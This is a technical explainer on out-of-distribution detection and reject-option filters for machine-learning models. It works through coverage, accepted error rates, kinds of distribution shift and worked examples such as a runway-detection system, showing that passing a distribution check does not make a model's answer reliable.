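# Reliability of accepted inputs after out-of-distribution rejection

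## What a distribution check does and what it leaves undecided

A trained model returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that names a dish when a user uploads a selfie, because it has no way to refuse. A distribution check is a filter that scores how closely each input resembles the training data and refuses inputs that score below a threshold. Most of the literature calls it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

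The system uses the model's answer for accepted inputs, which are those the check lets through. For a refused input, it uses a fallback, which may be a person, a slower model, a second sensor or a safe stop. Engineers install these checks so that they can rely on the model's answers to accepted inputs. However, a model may be wrong even about an ordinary input that resembles its training data, so passing the check does not by itself show that the answer is reliable.

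### One image on its way through

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a system that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It uses a small object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds. Before the detector runs, a distribution check computes four numbers from the image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The team had computed the same numbers for all the training images, fitted a curve to each, and marked the extremes, for instance the outermost 1 per cent, as regions with too little training data for the detector to be trusted.

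Suppose an image has ordinary brightness, saturation and entropy but very few edges, because the lens is out of focus. The check rejects the image because one of its values is out of range. In an aircraft, the fallback might then be the pilot. A sharper image of the same runway passes on all four measures, and the detector draws its box. The check does not assess whether that box is correct. If the detector has boxed a road by mistake, the rest of the system treats the wrong box as it would a correct one.

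Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this arrangement a separated rejector because the filter and the model share no information. Engineers can add the filter to an existing model, and the model doesn't run on rejected inputs. However, the filter cannot make use of the model's mistakes. Many other checks use the model's outputs or internal activations, so the model has to run first, and the system discards its answer if the input fails the check.

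### How a check scores an input

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier gives to its top answer. A low MSP suggests that the input is out of distribution, but out-of-distribution inputs can also score high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average MSP of 91 per cent.

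Energy scores use the classifier's logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. For logits f₁, f₂ and so on, the energy is −T · log Σ exp(fᵢ/T), where T is a scaling constant. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares a familiar image with a photograph of a house number from outside the training classes. The top probabilities were almost identical, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

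Distance scores use a network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final layer. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, relative to how widely the training features spread in each direction.

Density scores come from a separate generative model that estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. However, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models trained on pictures of dogs, trucks and horses assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to their training pictures. Simple image statistics, such as the four in the runway system, are the last family and need no neural network.

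None of these scores measures membership of the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a distance score measures how unusual an input's features are, that a probability score measures uncertainty between the known labels, and that either can miss an input from outside that distribution. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not needed features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from trucks, so the distance score detected the dogs barely better than chance. Dario and colleagues therefore reserve "OOD" for checks that read only the input and its accompanying data, and class anything that reads the model's activations or outputs as a monitor of the model. Under that rule, most published OOD detectors would be reclassified as model monitors.

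A distribution check needs a threshold to turn its scores into decisions. Researchers, including Liu and colleagues, usually choose one that accepts a large share of in-distribution data, often 95 per cent. At that setting, in their main comparison, 51 per cent of the out-of-distribution images also passed a check based on top probability, and 33 per cent passed one based on energy. This rule sets the share of in-distribution inputs the system will reject, but it does not take into account whether the system's answers are correct.

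### Three kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Inputs encountered in use can differ from the training data in several ways, and a check may detect only some of them.

Covariate shift is a change in how often inputs of each kind occur, while the right answer for each input stays the same. In the notation of *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and most other work, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. Examples include typed characters in place of handwritten ones and cartoons in place of photographs.

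Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs whose right answer is not among the answers it can give, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Researchers call these inputs near OOD when they closely resemble the training data and far OOD when they differ from it plainly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears, for which a meerkat is near OOD and a house number is far OOD.

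Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input. If doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension, some readings that were previously labeled normal will be labeled hypertensive. The distribution of readings has not changed, so a check on inputs cannot detect the shift.

Terminology varies between papers. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" and "semantic shift" interchangeably for new classes. A more important difference is what a check is for. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers for OOD detection, counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. A check built this way is meant to accept a cartoon cat even if the classifier doesn't recognise it.

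### Counting accepted errors

Two quantities describe what a filter does to a model's record. Coverage is the share of inputs that the filter accepts. The accepted error rate, which the literature calls selective risk, is the share of wrong answers among accepted inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the model as f and the filter as g, with g(x) = 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a refused one:

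coverage φ = E[g(x)]

accepted error rate R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

E is the average over inputs, y is the right answer, and ℓ is a loss that is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. On a finite set of labelled examples, the two quantities are the number of accepted inputs divided by the number of all inputs, and the number of wrong answers on accepted inputs divided by the number of accepted inputs.

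Every input falls into one of four cells. Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from its training data. They counted an answer as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew a box where there was none, or placed its box too loosely. With the distribution check as the only filter, their results fill the table like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
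|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| **Refused** | 15.0% | 4.1% |

Coverage is 80.9 per cent, and the error rate among accepted images is 16.1 divided by 80.9, or 19.9 per cent. Without any filter the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of images, so refusing almost a fifth of them barely changed the error rate. The detector was wrong on 21.5 per cent of the refused images, so the check picked out mistakes little better than refusing images at random would have. A count of refusals alone would have made the check look useful. The team chose a deliberately simple check to illustrate the principle, and a stronger one could well do better.

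When the team added medium blur, however, the unfiltered detector failed on 42 per cent of images. The check refused every blurred image, including those the detector had handled correctly, so it prevented all the errors but left no answers. Error rate and coverage should therefore be reported together. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to frame the design problem: fix the highest tolerable error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest tolerable coverage and minimise errors.

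Evaluations need a convention for counting inputs from new classes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) count every accepted OOD input as an error, which raises the accepted error rate. They also compute coverage over in-distribution inputs only, so their coverage figure can differ from Geifman and El-Yaniv's for the same filter on the same data.

### Design domain, training distribution and model scope

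The rows of the table concern the filter, and the columns concern the model. Treating these as the same division causes much confusion. It helps to distinguish three sets of inputs.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a written description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as weather, position or patient group. People decide these conditions in advance. For the runway system, they include clear daylight, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft within set limits of distance, approach angle and attitude.

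The training distribution is whatever process produced the training data, and it need not match the written conditions. When Dario and colleagues compared the public runway dataset with the position and attitude limits, only 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images fell inside them, and the team removed the others before training. The distribution's boundary is also vague. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of a ten-class image classifier in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. It isn't obvious at which step the images leave the distribution. Researchers usually avoid this problem by declaring the test images that came with the training set to be in-distribution and some other collection to be out-of-distribution.

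The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. Guérin and colleagues define it as {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the true answer. Retraining the network changes the scope, even if the training data and the design domain stay the same. Nobody can list the full scope, because that would require the true answer for every possible input. But anyone can check whether a labelled example is in the scope by comparing the model's output with its label.

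In the runway experiment, some inputs belong to one of these sets but not another. Fog is outside the design domain and absent from the training images, yet the detector was right on 71 per cent of images with the heaviest simulated fog. The distribution check rejected nearly 95 per cent of those foggy images. Of the ordinary test images, 65 per cent passed both the distribution check and a check on the aircraft's position and attitude, but the detector was wrong on about one in five of those that passed. Errors like these, on inputs from the training distribution, are called in-distribution errors.

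### How one problem became two fields

Hendrickx and colleagues trace the reject option, a model's ability to abstain, to papers that C. K. Chow and Martin Hellman published in 1970. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it further back, to a 1957 paper by Chow. Under Chow's rule, a model abstains when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. The rule addresses ambiguous inputs, which may be of a familiar kind but still leave the answer uncertain. Later work in this literature also rejected inputs that lie too far from the training examples, and Hendrickx and colleagues cite such work from 1985 onwards. They call these two kinds of refusal ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, respectively.

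In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel described detecting wrong answers and detecting unfamiliar inputs as "two related problems", and proposed a classifier's top probability, which is easy to compute, as a baseline for both. They reported the chance that a randomly chosen good input scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. On a standard set of small photographs, the figure was 93 per cent for telling right answers from wrong ones and 96 per cent for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so the same score seemed to serve both purposes.

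Researchers then began to study the two problems separately. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and describe a fast-growing literature around it. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues counted four largely separate fields that claimed to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics. They attributed the problem with OOD detection to the label used for scoring. OOD benchmarks use an outlier label, which records whether the input came from a different dataset, instead of a failure label, which records whether the classifier got the input wrong. If a classifier mistakes an in-distribution picture of a bear for an ape, such a benchmark rewards the check for accepting the picture.

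Some later work has tried to rejoin the fields. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best strategy has to trade off spotting misclassified inputs against separating familiar inputs from foreign ones. But Li, Sha and colleagues found in 2026 that most studies still treat the two tasks separately. This matters in practice because a score that does well on one task may do badly on the other. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) report that feature-distance scores designed for OOD detection are consistently worse than plain top probability at predicting a classifier's errors.

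### The assumption behind the filter

Anyone who uses a distribution check to safeguard answers assumes that a model is reliable wherever inputs resemble its training data. Guérin and colleagues describe OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection and attribute its popularity to a belief that a network's knowledge is equivalent to the contents of its training set.

Developers measure accuracy on test examples held back from training, which come from the same source as the training examples. The measured accuracy should carry over to inputs in use that also come from that source. Developers can't rely on it for inputs from elsewhere, where accuracy often falls, as it did for the brightened images. A filter that removes foreign inputs therefore seems to restore the conditions of the test, which is a reasonable argument for using one. Such filters are also convenient, since most need no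 examples of failure and no knowledge of what will go wrong.

However, the filter can only restore the test result, which includes errors. The classifier that was right on 93.7 per cent of ordinary images was wrong on the other 6.3 per cent, and a filter that accepts all ordinary images lets those errors through. Guérin and colleagues confirmed this by simulating a perfect filter. The test result is also an average over a particular mix of easy and hard inputs. If hard inputs become more common in use, the error rate among accepted inputs rises, even though each input on its own looks as familiar as before.

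## Wrong answers that pass the check

A wrong answer can pass a distribution check in two ways. The model may answer incorrectly on an input from the training distribution, which even a perfect check would accept. Or the input may come from outside that distribution, and the check wrongly accepts it. A better check reduces only the second kind of error.

### The most a perfect check can remove

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1,000 belong to classes the model has never seen. The model gets 5 per cent of the 9,000 known inputs wrong, which is 450 errors. It also gets all 1,000 novel inputs wrong, because the right answer is not among those it can give. The total is 1,450 errors, or 14.5 per cent. If a perfect check rejects the novel inputs and nothing else, the system answers 9,000 inputs and still gets 450 wrong, or 5 per cent.

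Now suppose that only 1 per cent of the inputs are novel. The model makes 100 errors on novel inputs and 495 on known ones, so its error rate is 5.95 per cent. The perfect check again lowers the rate to 5 per cent, but this time the drop is only 0.95 percentage points.

In general, if π is the share of novel inputs and e is the error rate on known inputs:

error rate without a check = π + (1 − π)e

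error rate with a perfect check = e

reduction = π(1 − e)

The reduction can never exceed π, the share of novel inputs.

| Novel inputs | Error rate without a check | Error rate with a perfect check | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 5% | 17% |

When novel inputs are rare, improving the model reduces errors more than improving the check. If 1 per cent of inputs are novel, raising the model's accuracy on known inputs from 95 to 97 per cent would bring the error rate to 3.97 per cent without a check. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, though. A check may still be worth having if errors on the rare novel inputs do serious harm.

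### A simulated perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector on real networks and counted how many of the networks' mistakes it rejected. They could do this because they knew which set each image came from. They used three standard image collections as known data: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in ten and a hundred classes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They paired each collection with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three contained novel classes, three contained the known test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images altered, usually imperceptibly, to make a network fail. With two network designs, the 27 pairings gave 54 scenarios.

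Across scenarios with novel classes, the median share of mistakes caught was below 0.93. The mistakes that were missed were on familiar images. The share caught was even lower for altered images and attacks.

The brightened images help explain the lower figures. The ten-class network was right on 93.7 per cent of the original images and 55.2 per cent of those brightened by a factor of three. Given 100 of each, a perfect detector would refuse all the brightened images, about 45 of which the network got wrong, and accept all the originals, including about 6 that the network got wrong. It would therefore catch 88 per cent of the errors, but more than half of its refusals would discard a right answer.

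Even 0.93 is probably higher than the detector would score in practice. If a model is 95 per cent accurate on known inputs, a perfect novelty check catches 93 per cent of its errors only when about 40 per cent of inputs are novel. Test sets assembled from whole image collections can contain that many novel inputs, but few working systems would receive so many.

The experiment also shows that a model can make correct predictions on brightened images outside its training set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial on neural networks, still teaches that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. That is true for new classes but false for the brightened images, unless they count as part of the training distribution, in which case there is no reason for the check to reject them.

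### Where in-distribution errors come from

Dario and colleagues note that engineers can rarely tell why a particular in-distribution error occurred. Researchers do know several general causes, which call for different remedies.

Some inputs do not determine a single answer. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection whose standard version has a thousand classes, show objects from several classes, but the label names only one. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and found that networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. More training data would not help much, because the photograph does not show which object the label names.

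Too little data causes errors that more data could fix, but the number of training examples can overstate how much data a model has. Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector on 6,410 images of only 22 runways. Images of the same runway were so similar that the team kept them together when splitting the data for training and validation. For learning what runways look like in general, the 6,410 images were equivalent to far fewer independent examples.

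A network trained on wrong labels may repeat their mistakes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that people can hardly tell a viola from a violin unless they compare the sizes side by side, so human labellers sometimes confuse them. If the test labels contain the same mistakes, the measured accuracy is wrong as well.

Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a rare subgroup. A model that is right on 95 per cent of inputs overall may be right on 96 per cent of the common kind and only 46 per cent of a kind that makes up 2 per cent of the data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier of dogs and vehicles that could equally be seen as a classifier of animals and vehicles for which the only animals photographed happened to be dogs. If the training data had included a few cats, cats would be in-distribution, but the classifier would have had few examples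 to learn from. The overall error rate also changes when a subgroup like this becomes more or less common, even if the model stays the same.

Misleading cues produce a similar pattern. In Coloured MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a digit's colour usually matches its label during training. A network can score well by reading the colour and ignoring the shape, but it then fails on the minority of digits whose colour doesn't match, even though these were in the training data too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) cites this collection as a case of high accuracy without robustness to shift.

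Papers differ on whether adversarial attacks count as in-distribution. Dario and colleagues list them as a known source of in-distribution errors, since the altered image looks ordinary to a person, while Guérin and colleagues put them among the out-of-distribution sets. An engineer reading a detection score needs to know which convention it follows.

In-distribution errors can also weaken the check. Engineers normally fit a detector to all the training data, including examples that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found 127 such examples among one network's 50,000 training examples. Many were outliers in the network's features, so they stretched the region that the detector treated as normal. The team took one detector, which draws boxes around the features of training images, and refitted it using only the examples that the network got right. The share of errors it caught rose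 slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77 on average across the 54 scenarios, with almost no loss of precision. The change requires no extra computation at run time.

### An unclear boundary

The arithmetic above depends on every input being clearly either known or novel. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is roughly true for new classes but not for most other changes. They cite Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, who found that even ordinary test images are almost never weighted averages of the training images. On a strict reading, only the training images themselves are certain to be in-distribution.

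Human judgment cannot settle which images are out-of-distribution, because images that are hard for people may not be hard for a network. Guérin and colleagues suggest a definition that would be unambiguous, in which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold that the user picks. But this definition applies to sets, so a filter cannot use it to decide whether to reject a single image. Unlike the usual definition, it also depends on the model.

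*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) reports that in some collections used as out-of-distribution data for ImageNet, more than half of the images contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. A detector that accepts these images is marked wrong for a reasonable decision. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found subtler cases. For example, one collection treats "basin" as a new class, but many of its "basin" pictures look the same as ImageNet's pictures of "lakeside".

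Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced a more extreme result to the same kind of mistake. A detector meant to flag unfamiliar documents had rated foreign documents as more familiar than known ones about two times in three. The foreign documents were memos, and the model's training data had included memos. After Balachandran deleted them and retrained the model, the same detector rated a known document as more familiar than a memo 91 per cent of the time. A low detection score therefore does not always mean that the detector is bad.

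### Why new inputs look familiar to a network

Even when the test data is sound, real detectors still accept many out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues argue that better tuning cannot fix this, because distance scores measure how unusual an input's features are, logit-based scores measure uncertainty about its label, and neither estimates the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

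A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95 per cent of test images from those classes correctly, yet the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen known input as more familiar than a randomly chosen foreign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats.

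Li and colleagues then asked how much of such failure any detector could avoid. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet and each of three foreign collections, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features to tell known images from foreign ones. This classifier, which they call an oracle, learns from examples of the foreign inputs, which a real detector does not have in advance. The team treats the oracle's errors on new images as irreducible because they come from features that do not distinguish known from foreign. The oracle could not cleanly separate the foreign images of *ImageNet-OOD* from the known ones. Even with a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score.

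A linear oracle might miss a pattern that a more flexible one would find, so "irreducible" may be too strong. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, trained both a linear classifier and a small neural network to tell known materials from new ones. The two differed by only 0.023 AUROC on average. On one task, concerning vibrations in crystals, the linear classifier scored 0.499, about chance, so the features there seem to contain no usable sign that a material is new. In other settings, the trained classifiers reached 0.7 to 1.0 while a detector based on the angle between feature vectors stayed near 0.5 to 0.6, which means the detector missed information that was present in the features.

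Li and colleagues found the same split for images, and they trace much of the avoidable error to irrelevant features. A network may compute hundreds of features, but only a few separate known inputs from a given foreign collection, and the Mahalanobis distance doesn't single those out. The team applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to known and foreign images together and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the 32 directions that helped detect *ImageNet-OOD* images worsened detection of photographs of textures and of plants and animals. An engineer therefore can't choose the directions without knowing what the foreign inputs will be.

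Balachandran's clean re-test supports the same conclusion. Across 19 settings and seven datasets, a classifier with access to the foreign labels scored 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to known data matched it.

Specialised systems may be worse than general ones at detecting foreign images. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) considers networks trained on a single kind of image, such as X-rays. The information that an image is an X-ray helps to detect foreign images, but it does not help to tell one disease from another, since every training image is an X-ray. The paper proves that a network under ideal compression discards this information completely, so the mutual information I(x_d; z) between the domain features x_d and the network's internal representation z is zero. Real training only approximates that ideal, so the proof explains a tendency, but it suggests that a medical classifier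 could accept an image that is not medical at all.

Scores based on logits inherit these problems because the network computes its logits from the same features. They also measure uncertainty about the label, which is different from novelty. Photographs with several objects make a network uncertain even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared those photographs with *ImageNet-OOD*, the scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about known images.

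### Attempts at repair

Several popular remedies leave the mismatch in place. One is to train a group of networks, or to treat a network's parameters as uncertain, and measure how much the plausible networks disagree. Researchers call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty caused by ambiguous inputs. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited data on airplanes, dogs and trucks, they argue, all plausible networks would agree even on inputs that belong to none of those classes. In a small test with those classes, detection of such inputs got worse as the training set grew.

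Another remedy is to add a class for everything else. The team trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain on a large collection of images from outside the known classes. It improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on known classes in unfamiliar styles or conditions, so the system would refuse or misjudge inputs that it could otherwise have handled.

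Generative models estimate p(x), the probability density of an input under the training distribution. That density alone cannot determine whether x is foreign, which depends on the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x). Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which known inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best detector treats larger values as more suspicious. A perfect model of the known data has its highest density at 0 and falls off equally on both sides, so it rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although foreign inputs almost never fall near −2. A bad model centred far to the left would rank the inputs better. Improving the density model can therefore make detection worse, and the engineer cannot compute the ratio without knowing something about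 the foreign inputs.

### How often new inputs pass

Li and colleagues measured 14 networks at the usual threshold, which accepts 95 per cent of known inputs. On average, more than 60 per cent of novel images passed checks based on logit scores. In the example of 10,000 inputs, 10 per cent of them novel, a 60 per cent pass rate means that the system accepts 600 novel inputs and gets all of them wrong. It also accepts 8,550 known inputs, with about 428 errors if the check rejects right and wrong answers on them equally often. The error rate among accepted inputs is then 11.2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent with a perfect check and 14.5 per cent with none.

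That average covers a wide range, and the main defence of distribution checks is that they do well on inputs that differ plainly from the training data (far OOD). *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a detector that let through 70 and 61 per cent of two collections of new classes close to ImageNet's, but only 18 per cent of texture photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it let through no handwritten digits. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports a method that adds a multimodal language model and let through about 4 per cent of far-OOD images on average, with an AUROC of 0.996. Progress is slower on inputs close to the training data (near OOD). In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), four scores on a standard ImageNet network let through between 68 and 81 per cent of one hard collection.

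The runway system shows the value of catching far-OOD inputs. Under the heaviest simulated noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and Dario and colleagues' simple check refused every one of them, which is the right outcome for a broken sensor.

Plain differences can still be hard to detect. Medium frosted-glass blur made the runway detector wrong on 39 per cent of images. The same check refused only about a fifth of the images, and the error rate among those it accepted was 41 per cent, slightly higher than with no check. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of images from industrial sorting, includes a task in which the known objects are almonds and related items. At the 95 per cent threshold, the detector with the best average record passed 93 per cent of rye flakes and 32 per cent of one type of glass shard, which it confused with almond shell.

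Whether a foreign image passes depends on the model's task as well as on the image, so an engineer cannot assume that a detector's pass rate in one application will hold in another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested confidence scores from three vision-language models, which match images to written class names. When the task was to identify pet breeds, between 2 and 15 per cent of a fixed set of foreign photographs passed. When the task was to classify satellite images, about 99 per cent of the same photographs passed, although they showed everyday objects and looked nothing like satellite images.

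### Refusing what the model gets wrong

A detector can miss novelty and still be useful if the model handles the inputs it misses. Averly and Chao (2023) build on this idea in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. In their account, a check should refuse every input from a new class, along with any known or shifted input that the model gets wrong. It should accept the rest, including shifted inputs that the model gets right. They call the approach "model-specific" because the check should refuse fewer inputs for a stronger model.

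On artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes, such as cartoons and graffiti, an ordinary network was right 36 per cent of the time and a network pretrained on captioned images was right 61 per cent of the time. A check based on top probability (MSP) accepted 72 per cent of the renditions for the ordinary network and 92 per cent for the pretrained one. Accepting more images makes sense when the network gets more of them right, even though it makes the check look worse as a detector of shift.

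A robust model makes acceptance more reasonable, but it doesn't make every accepted answer right. On the same figures, the check accepts 92 per cent of the renditions and the better network is right on only 61 per cent, so at least 31 per cent of all renditions must be accepted errors. At least a third of the better network's accepted answers were therefore wrong.

Which detector looks best also depends on whether the aim is to find foreign inputs or the network's errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on both tasks across their 54 scenarios, and the rankings differed. For instance, the detector that draws boxes around training features caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at finding foreign inputs.

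In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared MSP with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, by the share of foreign images that passed. MSP did about 28 per cent worse when the threshold had to accept 95 per cent of all known images, but about 17 per cent better when it had to accept 95 per cent of only those the network classified correctly. The ranking reversed because MSP tends to give low scores to images that the network gets wrong. The usual test requires a threshold low enough to accept most of those images, which also lets foreign images through.

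Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky reach a similar conclusion about newer detectors. In their experiments, these detectors improved on MSP mainly by no longer flagging misclassified known images, and hardly at all by finding more new classes. Krumpl and colleagues report an extreme case from tests on 56 versions of one network. GRAM, a score based on statistics from many layers, separated known from foreign images with an AUROC of about 0.90, whether or not the network had classified the known images correctly. At telling the network's right answers from its wrong ones, GRAM scored 0.50, no better than chance, while MSP scored 0.85. GRAM is the better novelty detector because its score doesn't depend on whether the network is right, but for the same reason it doesn't help detect in-distribution errors.

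Averly and Chao likewise found that MSP was the best of five scores at catching errors on known images and generally the best on shifted ones, but no score was consistently best on new classes. This is a reason to combine a novelty detector with a separate correctness score.

Detecting novelty is still useful in itself. A team may want to collect examples of new classes for the next round of training, and the current model always misclassifies inputs from those classes. For milder shifts, Li and colleagues agree with Averly and Chao that refusing everything unfamiliar is often a mistake. Designers try to make networks give the same answer when an image moves, darkens or comes from another hospital's scanner, and a check that refuses such images wastes that work. The two groups disagree about the remedy. Li and colleagues want detectors that estimate whether an input comes from a different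 distribution, while Averly and Chao would judge a detector by whether the model's answer is right.

The model-specific aim of rejecting inputs the network gets wrong better suits someone deciding whether to use an answer, because it counts in-distribution errors and accepted novel inputs on the same scale. But it needs more upkeep, because labels that mark the network's answers as wrong, unlike labels that mark images as foreign, become invalid when the team retrains the network. The team then has to run the new network on labelled examples and score the check again.

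## Measuring the error rate of accepted inputs

To find out whether a filter makes accepted answers more reliable, an engineer must run the model and the filter on labelled examples and count the mistakes. Choosing the examples takes more care than counting the mistakes, because the choice can determine the result.

### Running the test

The engineer first fixes the model, the filter and the filter's threshold, since the result holds only for that combination. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, see no guarantee that a filter will do equally well with another model or in another application. (They are the same four researchers who simulated the perfect detector.)

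The next step is to collect labelled inputs that were not used to build the system, in the proportions expected in use. If one landing in twenty takes place in fog, one test image in twenty should show fog. The test should also include inputs from classes the model was not trained on, and any answer the model gives to them counts as wrong.

To measure how rejection changes the error rate, an engineer has to run the model on every test input, including those the filter rejects. Deployed systems often don't compute answers for rejected inputs, so engineers cannot tell from the logs whether a rejection prevented an error or discarded a correct answer. For each test input, the engineer records whether the filter accepted it and whether the model's answer was correct, then compares the error rate on all inputs with the error rate on accepted ones.

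Evaluators also need to define a wrong answer before measuring the error rate. Dario and colleagues counted a runway box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two boxes covered. The usual threshold is 50 per cent, and the same detector would probably have made fewer errors by that standard.

Often nobody knows the proportions in advance. Krumpl and colleagues, for instance, treat the share of foreign inputs in use as an unknown. The engineer can then test each kind of input separately and combine the results for several plausible mixtures. If each kind makes up a share w of all inputs:

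accepted error rate = Σ w · (share wrong and accepted) / Σ w · (share accepted)

Averaging the error rates on accepted inputs of each kind would give the wrong overall rate, because the filter may accept most clear images and hardly any foggy ones.

### When a filter lowers the error rate

Let e be the model's error rate without a filter, a the share of its wrong answers that the filter refuses, and b the share of its right answers that the filter refuses. The accepted error rate is then:

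R = e(1 − a) / [e(1 − a) + (1 − e)(1 − b)]

R is below e when 1 − a is smaller than the whole denominator. Subtracting e(1 − a) from both sides leaves (1 − e)(1 − a) < (1 − e)(1 − b), which simplifies to a > b. So a filter lowers the error rate only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. If a is smaller than b, the accepted answers have a higher error rate than the model's answers as a whole.

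A filter's effect is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for each right one. A filter that refuses a share a of the wrong answers and a share b of the right ones multiplies the odds by (1 − a)/(1 − b). The runway system's distribution check refused 20.3 per cent of the wrong answers and 18.8 per cent of the right ones, so it multiplied the odds by 0.98. To halve the error rate while refusing the same share of right answers, it would have had to refuse about 64 per cent of the wrong ones.

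Refusing inputs at random makes a and b equal, apart from chance variation, so it doesn't change the error rate of accepted inputs at any coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, uses random refusal as its baseline. Some filters do not beat this baseline, although any filter should.

In an experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a small classifier misclassified about 32 per cent of a test set made up of ordinary photographs and versions with altered lighting. One filter, fitted to the classifier's own features, rejected 22.8 per cent of the wrong answers. It also rejected 22.8 per cent of the right ones (calculated from the published figures), so it did no better than rejecting images at random. A second filter used features from an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. It rejected 57 per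 cent of the wrong answers and 45 per cent of the right ones, which lowered the error rate to 27 per cent among the images it accepted, about half of the total.

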